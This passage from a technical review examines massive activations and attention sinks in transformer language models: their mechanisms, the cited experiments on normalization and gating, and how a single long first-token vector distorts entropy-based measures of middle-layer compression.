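$$F_k(h)\approx\sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h)=h^{\top}S_k h,\qquad S_k=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_{ki}\left(g_iu_i^{\top}+u_ig_i^{\top}\right).$$

The matrix $S_k$ is symmetric, so we can split $h^{\top}S_kh$ into one term per eigenvector. An eigenvector $s$ of length 1 with eigenvalue $\lambda$ contributes $\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$. In most coordinates no eigenvalue stands out, but in the spiking coordinates one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If we keep only that term,

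$$F_k(h)\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$. The last step holds because RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, once we move its learned scale into the weights. (In the paper the final line reads $\lambda_k\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$. This must be a slip, since the line before it contains the squared projection.)

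Squaring the cosine widens the gap in output between vectors aligned with $s$ and unrelated ones. With 4,096 coordinates, a vector unrelated to $s$ has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096 on average, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 produces 1,024 times as much. Since $\lambda_k is$ also unusually large in these coordinates, one block can turn an ordinary token into one with massive activations.

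### Why the affected coordinates rise together

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that a model's spiking coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, which they call the trigger direction. This makes the token's alignment with $s$ a common cause of the spikes. If $z=d\cos^2\theta$, two spiking coordinates receive $\lambda_1z$ and $\lambda_2z$. Their ratio is $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ for every token, and their correlation across tokens is 1, or −1 if the eigenvalues have opposite signs. Neither coordinate affects the other, so overwriting the block's output in one leaves the output in the other unchanged, at least until the next normalization step, where the overwrite changes the number that both are divided by.

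The shared direction probably comes from individual neurons. A few neurons have abnormally large weights $w_{ki}$ in the spiking coordinates, and their two weight vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, are nearly parallel. If one such neuron supplies almost the whole output and $g_i=c\,u_i$, the output in coordinate $k$ is $w_{ki}\,c\,(u_i\cdot h)^2$. Every coordinate then depends on the same projection $u_i\cdot h$ and differs only in the weight $w_{ki}$.

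The 2024 measurements fit well with a driver that scales both coordinates together. If the magnitudes 2,622 and 1,547 in LLaMA2-7B belong to one token and 802 and 477 to the other, the ratio between the coordinates is 1.69 at the first token and 1.68 at the second, although the magnitudes differ more than threefold between tokens. Such a driver should also produce the same relative variation in each coordinate, and the standard deviation is 5.5% of the mean in both (141/2,557 and 83/1,507).

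One such token is enough to produce an almost perfect correlation, as in the opening example. If the two coordinates had their average values of 2,557 and −1,507 at the first token, and were independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 at 4,095 others, their correlation would be −0.9997. Standardizing each coordinate, which worked best against outlier dimensions, can't help here because computing a correlation already standardizes them. Leaving out the first token works in LLaMA2-13B, but in Mixtral a researcher would also have to find and leave out the delimiters and common words that carry massive activations.

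It is hard to say how many published results this has distorted. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) warn that massive values can dominate norms, distances and similarities. They say this could affect several kinds of analysis, including searches for directions that represent a concept or make a model refuse a request. For those searches, the distortion is so far only a plausible risk.

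### Why nearly any first token triggers the amplifier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text and checked for massive activations. Massive activations appeared for 98.4% of tokens in the two Qwen2.5 models, 99.65% to 99.77% in three Llama models, and 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose vectors had hardly changed from their random starting values. The same tokens rarely triggered massive activations when they appeared later in a text.

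The first position is special because the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1. The attention block therefore multiplies the token's normalized vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. At later positions, the block also mixes in the values of earlier tokens, so its output depends on them. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the fixed matrix moves first tokens toward the trigger direction. A linear map can do this for 150,000 different tokens only if it stretches one direction much more than the others, or if the tokens' vectors already have something in common.

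An experiment by Ngnawé and colleagues supports this explanation. They studied vision-language models built on 18 text models, and fed single artificial vectors into the first position. Vectors in every direction they tried triggered massive activations if they were short enough, even though they matched no item in the vocabulary. This is probably another effect of normalization, which gives the attention block a vector of standard length however short the original was. The block's output is then added to the very short original, so the sum points mostly in the output's direction.

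Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, add that mixing also shortens the output. They treat the value vectors in a head as unit vectors that all have the same cosine $\alpha$ with a common axis. If a token attends to the others with weights $p_0,p_1,\dots$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

$$\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

For the first token, the sum of squared attention weights is 1, so the squared length is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1, which gives a squared length of 0.37 when $\alpha^2=0.3$. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length does fall, from 0.87 at the first token to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. But length can't be the whole signal, because in Llama 3.2 1B the first two tokens have lengths of 1.04 and 1.03, yet massive activations form at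 the first and not the second. The direction of the output must provide most of the signal.

Llama models normally receive a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Peng and colleagues removed it because it could explain why the first position always looks the same. After two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors of different first tokens still pointed in almost the same direction. They also cite an experiment by other researchers, who stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens. That token then became an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention whatever its meaning. First tokens with massive activations are usually attention sinks too.

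Mistral-7B seems to be an exception. In version 0.3, 87% of heads gave the first position more than 30% of their attention when it held a BOS token, and only 2% did without one. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the first. However, Sun, Chen and colleagues ran version 0.1 without a BOS token and found massive activations at the first token, as well as at delimiters and some common words. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns attention and the other activations, but the papers don't establish whether they are.

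Periods and newlines develop massive activations through a different process. In early layers, their vectors align closely with the learned scale of RMSNorm, so they are unusually long after normalization. Many heads at such a token then attend mostly to the token itself, regardless of what came before. This leaves the token nearly as isolated as a first token, and the same matrices move it toward the trigger direction. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that training settles on first tokens and delimiters because the first token is the only one visible from every position, and delimiters carry little meaning that could be lost.

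### One layer, or one coordinate?

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (May 2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues argue that massive activations emerge in a single layer. They studied Qwen3-4B in detail and located the layer in ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-3 and DeepSeek families. Their results mostly agree with those of the other studies. They place the layer at 7 in Qwen3 8B, 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and 2 in Mistral-7B. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, where they place it at 6, while Peng and colleagues found the first token's vector already large and stable after layer 2.

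Their main addition concerns the learned scale of RMSNorm, which the derivation above moved into the weights. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is concentrated on the coordinates with the largest learned scales, so it enters the feed-forward block with a much larger norm than other tokens' vectors. Deleting this normalization step made the massive activations smaller but didn't remove them. With the feed-forward block of layer 7 deleted, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. The paper's title is therefore somewhat too strong, since other parts of the network can also produce large values.

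In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the trigger for massive activations to one coordinate. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894 of the normalized input to the feed-forward block of layer 2. In a sequence of five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that coordinate and less than 2 in magnitude in every other. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in coordinate 894. The team then fed random vectors to the block. It produced massive activations when they swapped a vector's largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742.

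They also prove that the output grows with the square of the value in any such coordinate. If the value $x$ of coordinate $i$ grows while the others stay fixed, both inputs to neuron $j$ become roughly proportional to $x$. SiLU passes the first input on if it is positive and reduces it to about zero if it is negative, so each neuron with a positive first input contributes a term proportional to $x^2$. For coordinate 894, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients, and its output weights are concentrated on the spiking coordinates. This is the single-neuron case described earlier, in which the neuron's output weights fix the ratios between the coordinates.

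Mao and colleagues nevertheless present their account as a rival to the trigger direction. The derivation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues assumes that SiLU barely changes its inputs, and in their tests this held approximately for only one of six models. The table shows the cosine and the ratio of lengths between the neurons' inputs to SiLU and its outputs at first tokens, both of which would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing.

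| Model | Layer | Gating coordinate | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (distilled into Llama) | 2 | 717 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The assumption clearly fails for the two Qwen-based models (including QwQ), at least when we average over all neurons. But the massive values come from a few neurons, and the approximation only has to hold for those. SiLU changes an input of 10 by less than 0.01%, but it turns an input of −10 into almost 0. If thousands of other neurons have negative inputs, the cosine will be low even though the quadratic formula is accurate for the neurons that produce the massive values.

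Ngnawé and colleagues provide some evidence that it is. They searched for the input direction that maximizes the massive output with the real SiLU in place, and compared it with the eigenvector. The two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 in every model they checked. The test is indirect because it used the blocks that produce massive activations at image tokens, which are usually later than the ones for text. It also showed a limitation of the quadratic formula, which gives the same output for $h$ and $-h$, whereas the actual block responds to only one of them.

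The evidence that one coordinate controls everything is weaker. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share is normally 0.89, and it stayed near that when they lowered the coordinate from 8.8 to 0, and even to −2.5. It dropped to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. If a large positive value were necessary, setting the coordinate to 0 should have lowered the share. Apparently the other coordinates can keep the input close enough to the trigger, which is easier to explain if the trigger is a direction with a large component along coordinate 894.

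### Does a second stream make them unnecessary?

A model uses its residual stream both as working memory and to produce its final prediction. Massive activations may be a makeshift solution to the conflict between these two roles, in which case a model with a separate stream for its predictions wouldn't develop them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, June 2026) tested this idea by training small two-stream models with 160 and 290 million parameters. Layers can write to and erase from the first stream but can only add to the second, and the model makes its predictions from the second alone.

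The second stream developed an outlier anyway, in the same coordinate as the first. At 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate's average magnitude was 7 times that of the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in an ordinary transformer of the same size. But the largest coordinate was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, while in the ordinary model this ratio was about 1. A penalty on writing to the second stream raised that stream's ratio from 3.4 to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the model needs the feature and will rebuild it wherever it reads out its answer.

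That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The layers update the second stream by adding a learned transformation of the first. This transformation starts as a plain copy, so an outlier in the first stream will appear in the second unless training removes it, which would also explain why both have it in the same coordinate. Vemula trained only one model per configuration and acknowledges that the magnitudes are modest compared with those in large models. The ordinary 290-million-parameter model is also an odd baseline because its outlier wasn't concentrated on the first token.

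Other experiments show that models can learn to do without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every head has an extra learned key and value that don't depend on the text. It predicted text as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues nearly eliminated them in 7-billion-parameter models by changing the normalization, without raising perplexity. Models seem to need some constant that their heads can use, and a massive activation is one way to supply it. This would also explain the original test, because a trained model that relies on the constant will break when someone deletes it.

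A newer proposal is that massive activations make a network more robust. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations push a token's vector away from the boundaries where the network's behavior changes abruptly. In language models, they found that the growth of massive activations during training closely follows the growth in accuracy under small adversarial changes to the token embeddings. But many things grow as a model trains, so training progress could be the common cause of both. Researchers would need to intervene on the massive activations themselves to show that they produce the robustness.

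## Attention sinks and whether massive activations cause them

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token in a typical prompt. This token, an attention sink, is the same in every prompt, so it carries no information about the text.

Gu, Pang and colleagues proposed a measure of how common sinks are in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). Their sink rate is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 30%. On 64-token texts, it was 99% in Llama 3 8B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in the largest GPT-2. With random tokens instead of text, it was still 91% in Llama 3 8B.

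The first token usually has massive activations as well as an attention sink, so the massive activations may cause the sink. If they always do, a researcher could remove both at once. But if sinks can form without massive activations, sinks could still be a common cause in a model that has no massive activations.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it must attend to something even when its function isn't needed, which for some heads is most of the time. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. Of the tokens in their example, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head's output is therefore large after an apostrophe and almost zero elsewhere.

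If a head gives the sink a weight of $a$, and $u$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values, its output is

$$o = a\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a)\,u.$$

When $v_{\text{sink}}$ is close to zero, the output is approximately $(1-a)\,u$. With $a = 0.95$, that is a twentieth of the length of $u$. Spreading attention evenly would also shrink the output, since the average of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.1, but it would add a blend of all the tokens' content.

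*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and calls this explanation widely discussed. It also reports sinks at BERT's separator tokens and at background patches in vision transformers. In both cases, the sink carries little information about the input.

Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by training Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. The standard version had a sink rate of 18%. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately so the weights don't have to sum to 1, lowered the rate to 0.4%. When they divided the sigmoid scores by their sum, it rose to 30%. At 1 billion parameters, switching to sigmoid lowered the sink rate from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss only from 3.07 to 3.10. The sigmoid models also had no massive activations.

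Another of their experiments shows that the sink's value has to be small. They gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. This key became the sink in 73% of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head. But when they fixed the value vector at a length of 20, the extra key was a sink in only 1.5% of heads, and the first token was again a sink in 26%.

### How normalization supplies a fixed key

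A sink token has to score higher than the other tokens almost regardless of the text. Suppose a head should give 90% of its attention to the first of 1,000 tokens, and the other 999 have equal scores. The first token's score must then be higher than theirs by $\ln(9 \times 999) \approx 9.1$ for nearly every query. That is much easier to learn if the first token's key is always the same.

According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, massive activations and normalization together produce such a key. In the Llama 2 7B example from the previous section, normalization turned the first token into a vector with 55 and −32.5 in two coordinates and almost nothing in the rest. A head multiplies this vector by its key matrix. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the matrix rows for those two coordinates, the key is

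$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 55\,w_1 - 32.5\,w_2,$$

whichever token comes first. (Llama also rotates keys according to position, but the first position is always the same.) The keys of ordinary tokens vary much more. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to the ordinary keys, so the first token always has a large lead. In other heads the queries are about equally far from both, and no sink forms.

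In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token has a far longer residual-stream vector than other tokens, but shorter keys and values. An attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them, so the first token attracts attention because its keys have a higher cosine with the queries, not because its activations are large. Its value vector also comes from the few coordinates with massive activations, so training can presumably keep it short by adjusting a few rows of the value matrix.

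Massive activations don't guarantee a sink, either. If a text consists of one token repeated 64 times, every position in a Llama model has the same vector, with massive activations. Attention then spreads evenly, and the first token's average share is about 7%. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of zero for such texts in Llama and Mistral models. In the largest GPT-2, which adds a different vector at each position, the rate was 62%.

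GPT-2 also forms its sinks differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) points to the query bias, a learned vector that a head adds to every query. The bias changes a given key's score by the same amount for every query, so a key that aligns with the bias can gain attention from all of them. The paper concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all models.

If the geometric account is right, smaller heads should have fewer sinks, because they have less room to separate the sink's key from the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with the same total width divided into heads of different sizes. The sink rate fell from 46.0% with 32 heads of 128 coordinates to 11.0% with 512 heads of 8.

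### What sinks do to attention maps and comparisons of heads

Attention maps suggest that the first token is by far the most important one, because they show the weights without the values. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that includes both. If token $j$ has weight $a_j$ and value $v_j$ (after the head's output projection), and the output is $o$, its contribution is

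$$c_j = a_j\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|}\,\cos(o, v_j).$$

The contributions sum to 1, and a negative contribution means the token opposes the output. In the heads shown from Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives most of the attention but contributes very little.

Researchers tested the contribution measure by deleting the values of the highest-ranked tokens in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Perplexity rose more when they ranked tokens by contribution than when they ranked them by attention. They left sink tokens out of this test, so attention weights must also be a poor guide to the importance of ordinary tokens.

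Their results also count against the view that sinks are merely passive. The first token's value vector tends to point away from the other tokens' values. If it equals $-0.3u$, the output is $(1-1.3a)\,u$, which reaches zero at $a \approx 0.77$, so a head can output zero without giving the sink all its attention.

A head that attends to a sink most of the time may still be important. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies the heads a model uses for an unusual arithmetic task, in which every sum is off by one. Many of these heads attend to BOS, mostly at positions that don't matter for the task.

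Within a head, the attention weight $a$ on the sink also scales all the other weights by $1-a$, so the weights on two unrelated tokens can rise and fall together as $a$ changes. Dividing those weights by $1-a$ removes this shared factor.

A shared sink can hide large differences between heads. If two heads each give 90% of their attention to the first token and the remaining 10% to completely different tokens, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, is only 0.1 bits out of a possible 1.

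*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) used this measure and found that heads in the same layer are often close together. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) reports that nearly all heads in the last layers have similar attention maps of vertical columns, meaning that most tokens attend to the same few. Shared sinks would produce both patterns, but their role in these results is an inference.

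Sinks can also create correlations between the lengths of heads' output vectors. If two heads attend mostly to the sink at the same tokens, both outputs shrink there, even if the heads do unrelated jobs at other tokens. Li and colleagues measured correlations in output length and report that the shared residual stream inflates them within a layer by orders of magnitude. Sinks may account for some of this inflation, and repeating the analysis on a model trained without sinks could test that.

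### Models trained without massive activations

Several findings suggest that massive activations cause sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama 2 7B the first token's vector becomes much longer in the same layer where the sink appears, and infers that this length is a critical precursor of the sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) argues that models control attention through massive activations, and deleting these activations from a trained Llama 3 model eliminates its sinks.

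Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Added output normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
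| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The added normalization acts on each block's output, which limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. The query-key variant also normalizes the attention block's input, but only for the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one coordinate can't shrink the others and no longer yields a sparse, constant vector.

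All three changes greatly reduced the massive activations, but sinks remained common. The query-key variant is the clearest case because its largest value, 92, is below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation, whereas 520 might still qualify. The last two rows show that massive activations can also grow without more sinks. When the loss covered only late positions, the largest value was ten times the standard one, but the sink rate was less than a third as high.

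The table gives one figure for each version, so small differences between sink rates may be due to chance. But if sinks required massive activations, only a very large fluctuation could explain a sink rate of 42%.

### Why deletion abolishes sinks in a finished model

The Llama 3 result and the retraining results are compatible, because deleting massive activations tests whether a particular trained network uses them, while retraining tests whether a network of that kind needs them.

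In a trained pre-norm model, the key matrices turn the massive coordinates into a fixed key, and training has aligned the queries with it. In the Llama 2 example, deleting the massive values lowers the first token's RMS from about 46 to about 1, so its other coordinates are roughly 46 times larger after normalization than they were before the deletion. The key then varies with the first token and resembles any other key. The sink disappears because training never required the other weights to produce one.

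A model that never has massive activations can learn another way to establish a stable reference point during training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the DynamicTanh model still uses the first token for this purpose, by some means that doesn't depend on magnitude. Fine-tuning similarly let BERT adapt to the loss of its outlier dimensions.

Deleting massive activations in a standard Llama model doesn't adjust for only one common cause, because it also changes where most heads attend. A model trained without massive activations may still have attention sinks, so it's still necessary to check for them.

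### Could sinks cause massive activations?

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that attention sinks cause massive activations, rather than the reverse. During training, a token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them. RMSNorm weakens these gradients when the token's vector is long, since doubling a vector's length halves the effect of a small change on the normalized result. A vector with an RMS of 46 would receive about 1/46 of the gradient it would receive through normalization at an RMS of 1. On this account, massive activations develop because they protect the token from excessive gradients.

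*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarizes a test of this idea using V-scale, a modification that reduces the gradients flowing through the value vectors. V-scale suppressed massive activations, but the sinks persisted. The gradient account predicts this, but it would also happen if V-scale removed some other reason for massive activations. The model trained with loss only on late positions is hard to reconcile with the account, because it had few sinks and by far the largest activations. Perhaps its remaining sink heads concentrated the gradients unusually strongly, but nobody seems to have shown this.

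*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with each other, while massive activations limit how much the sink token mixes with other tokens. In its experiments, suppressing massive activations could weaken the sinks, but removing the sink token's value vector restored them.

This fits the extra-key experiment, where heads stopped attending to a sink once its value vector was long. Heads seem to need a token with a recognizable key and a value vector that adds little to their output. Massive activations provide both in standard models, but an extra learned key or a change to the value vector can do the same.

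### Gates that let a head switch off

A more direct solution is to let each head turn off its output. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by multiplying the attention output by a gate, a number the model computes from the current token. Its models, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, had no attention sinks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried several gates in their 7-billion-parameter setup. One gate per head, computed from the token's current vector, lowered the sink rate to 6.4% and the largest activation to 186, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. The sink rate was 41.3% when the gate was a learned constant and 41.1% when it depended only on the token's position. A useful gate therefore has to respond to the context, which suggests that sinks let a head turn its contribution on or off for each token.

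The location of the gate also matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment with a gate directly after the value projection. The largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. A gate on the values may keep the sink's value small, which would remove one reason for massive activations, but the head would still have to place its attention somewhere.

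The same paper's pilot results for gates were less encouraging. In small models tested on at most 768 tokens, a gate cut the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but attention to sinks fell by only 17%, which was within the variation between training runs.

### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

The softmax argument explains why a head needs a way to do nothing, but not why so many heads do nothing so often. Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful.

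An upper bound on how strongly one token's starting vector can affect another token's final vector comes from multiplying the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then adding up the results for all paths. If every head gives 80% of its attention to a sink, at most 20% is left for other tokens at each step. With a single head per layer, a path that moves between ordinary tokens three times then has a weight of at most 0.2³, or 0.8%.

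To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread to other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the BOS token. But removing BOS may also break the model in other ways, which could partly explain the greater spread. In the small models they trained with BOS always first, removing it lowered the sink rate from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

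The account also predicts more sinks in larger models. With a stricter threshold of 80% of a head's attention, the share of sink heads was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. However, sinks also become more common when training goes well. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, doubling the training data raised the sink rate from 46.0% to 63.3% without changing the model's size.

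Studies disagree on whether training on longer contexts produces more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models and found almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, but many more with longer texts. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the sink rate was already 42.1% with a maximum of 256 tokens and barely rose with longer maximums. When the loss covered only positions after 1,024, where there are the most tokens to mix, the sink rate fell sharply. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough for the prediction. Differences in model size and training may explain part of the disagreement, but the sharp fall is a serious problem for the idea that long contexts make sinks necessary.

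### Removing sink heads, or the sinks themselves

If sink heads mostly do nothing, deleting them should do little harm. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) first deleted one head at a time in three models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Deleting a head with high attention to BOS hardly changed the score. They then deleted the heads with the highest BOS attention together and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks.

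| Model | Share pruned | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Accuracy fell less than with two standard pruning methods, but these heads aren't useless. Pruning them almost tripled Llama's perplexity and lowered its MMLU score from 65.3% to 52.4%. A rival method that chose heads by their weights and activations raised perplexity only to 10.8, although it reduced accuracy more.

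One likely reason is that Sok and colleagues identified the sink heads on MMLU questions. A head like the one for apostrophes could be idle on nearly all of those questions and still be needed for ordinary text. A high sink score means that a head contributed little on the sampled texts, but it may not reliably indicate what the head does on other texts.

Another option is to keep the heads and remove the sinks through further training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added an on-off switch for every attention link between two tokens in already trained models, then trained the models to use as few links as possible while keeping the loss near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

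The switches act after softmax, so a token can attend to nothing. Most sinks in GPT-2 must have disappeared, because the training texts had 64 tokens, and a head in which every token attends to the first would need at least 1.5% of the possible links. The circuits that explain specific tasks also had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. On a task that involved copying a letter, the heads that mattered clearly attended to an earlier token at a fixed distance.

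## One token's norm and the apparent compression of middle layers

In many language models, the vectors for a text's tokens seem to collapse onto almost a single direction in the middle layers and spread out again near the end. Researchers call this pattern a compression valley. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) interpreted it as an information bottleneck, in which the middle layers filter out noise and keep what is useful. This interpretation was natural because the middle layers also produced the best text embeddings (single vectors that represent whole texts). On 32 embedding tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, some middle layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2% to 16%. The paper left the cause of the compression to future research.

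Their measure pools all the tokens in a text, so it can't distinguish between many tokens becoming more alike and one token's vector becoming very long, as happens to a first token with massive activations.

### Matrix-based entropy

Let $X$ be a table with one row for each token's residual-stream vector, and let $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ be its singular values. The matrix-based entropy is

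$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,\qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of all the rows, so $p_j$ is the share of that total along the $j$-th direction. If all tokens lie on one line, $p_1$ is 1 and the entropy is 0. If 100 tokens have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other, every $p_j$ is 1/100 and the entropy is $\ln 100$ (about 4.6 nats), the maximum for 100 tokens. $e^H$ is roughly the number of directions the tokens use.

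Many papers also measure anisotropy with $p_1$, the share of the largest singular value. This measure can differ greatly from the average cosine similarity that Ethayarajh and others used.

### One long vector is enough

In October 2025, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single long row forces the entropy down. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $M = \|x_0\|^2$ its squared length. Let $R$ be the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_0$ and the vector $x_i$ of token $i$. The alignment term

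$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

is 0 if every other token is at right angles to the first, and 1 if they all lie on the same line as the first. The theorem is

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\geq\; M + \alpha R.$$

This is because $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squares that can be obtained by projecting every row onto a single direction. In the direction of $x_0$, the first token contributes $M$ and each other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, so $\sigma_1^2$ must be at least the sum of these terms.

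Dividing by the total squared length $M+R$ shows that $p_1$ is at least $p = (M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. The entropy is highest if the remaining share, $1-p$, is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of $X$. This gives the bound

$$H(X) \leq -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

For example, suppose a text has a BOS token and 99 other tokens whose vectors have norm 1 and are at right angles to the BOS vector. The table shows the entropy for different BOS norms, first when the 99 vectors are at right angles to each other and then when they are identical.

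| Norm of BOS | BOS share of squared length | Entropy, others all different | Entropy, others identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.61 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.98 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 96% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.06 |

When BOS has a norm of 100, the entropy can't exceed 0.10 nats, however varied the other 99 tokens are. Going from completely uniform to completely varied tokens raises the entropy by 4.55 nats when BOS has a norm of 1, but by only 0.045 nats when it has a norm of 100, so the measure has lost almost all its sensitivity to those 99 tokens.

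When the other tokens are all different, increasing the norm of BOS leaves the average cosine similarity between tokens at 0 but raises the share of the largest singular value from 1% to 99%. A researcher could therefore call the same activations perfectly isotropic or extremely anisotropic, depending on the measure.

Subtracting the average row doesn't solve the problem, because the BOS direction still accounts for about 99% of the squared length afterwards. Longer texts do weaken the effect. With 999 other tokens, the upper limit is 0.93 nats, or 13% of the possible 6.9, compared with 2% for the shorter text.

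### Evidence from trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the entropy, the BOS norm and the sink rate at every layer of six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. They used the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. In each model, the entropy fell where the BOS norm rose relative to the other tokens' norms, and sinks appeared at about the same depth. In a given model, the drop in entropy occurred at the same layer for every text. The pattern also held for code, web pages and harder mathematics.

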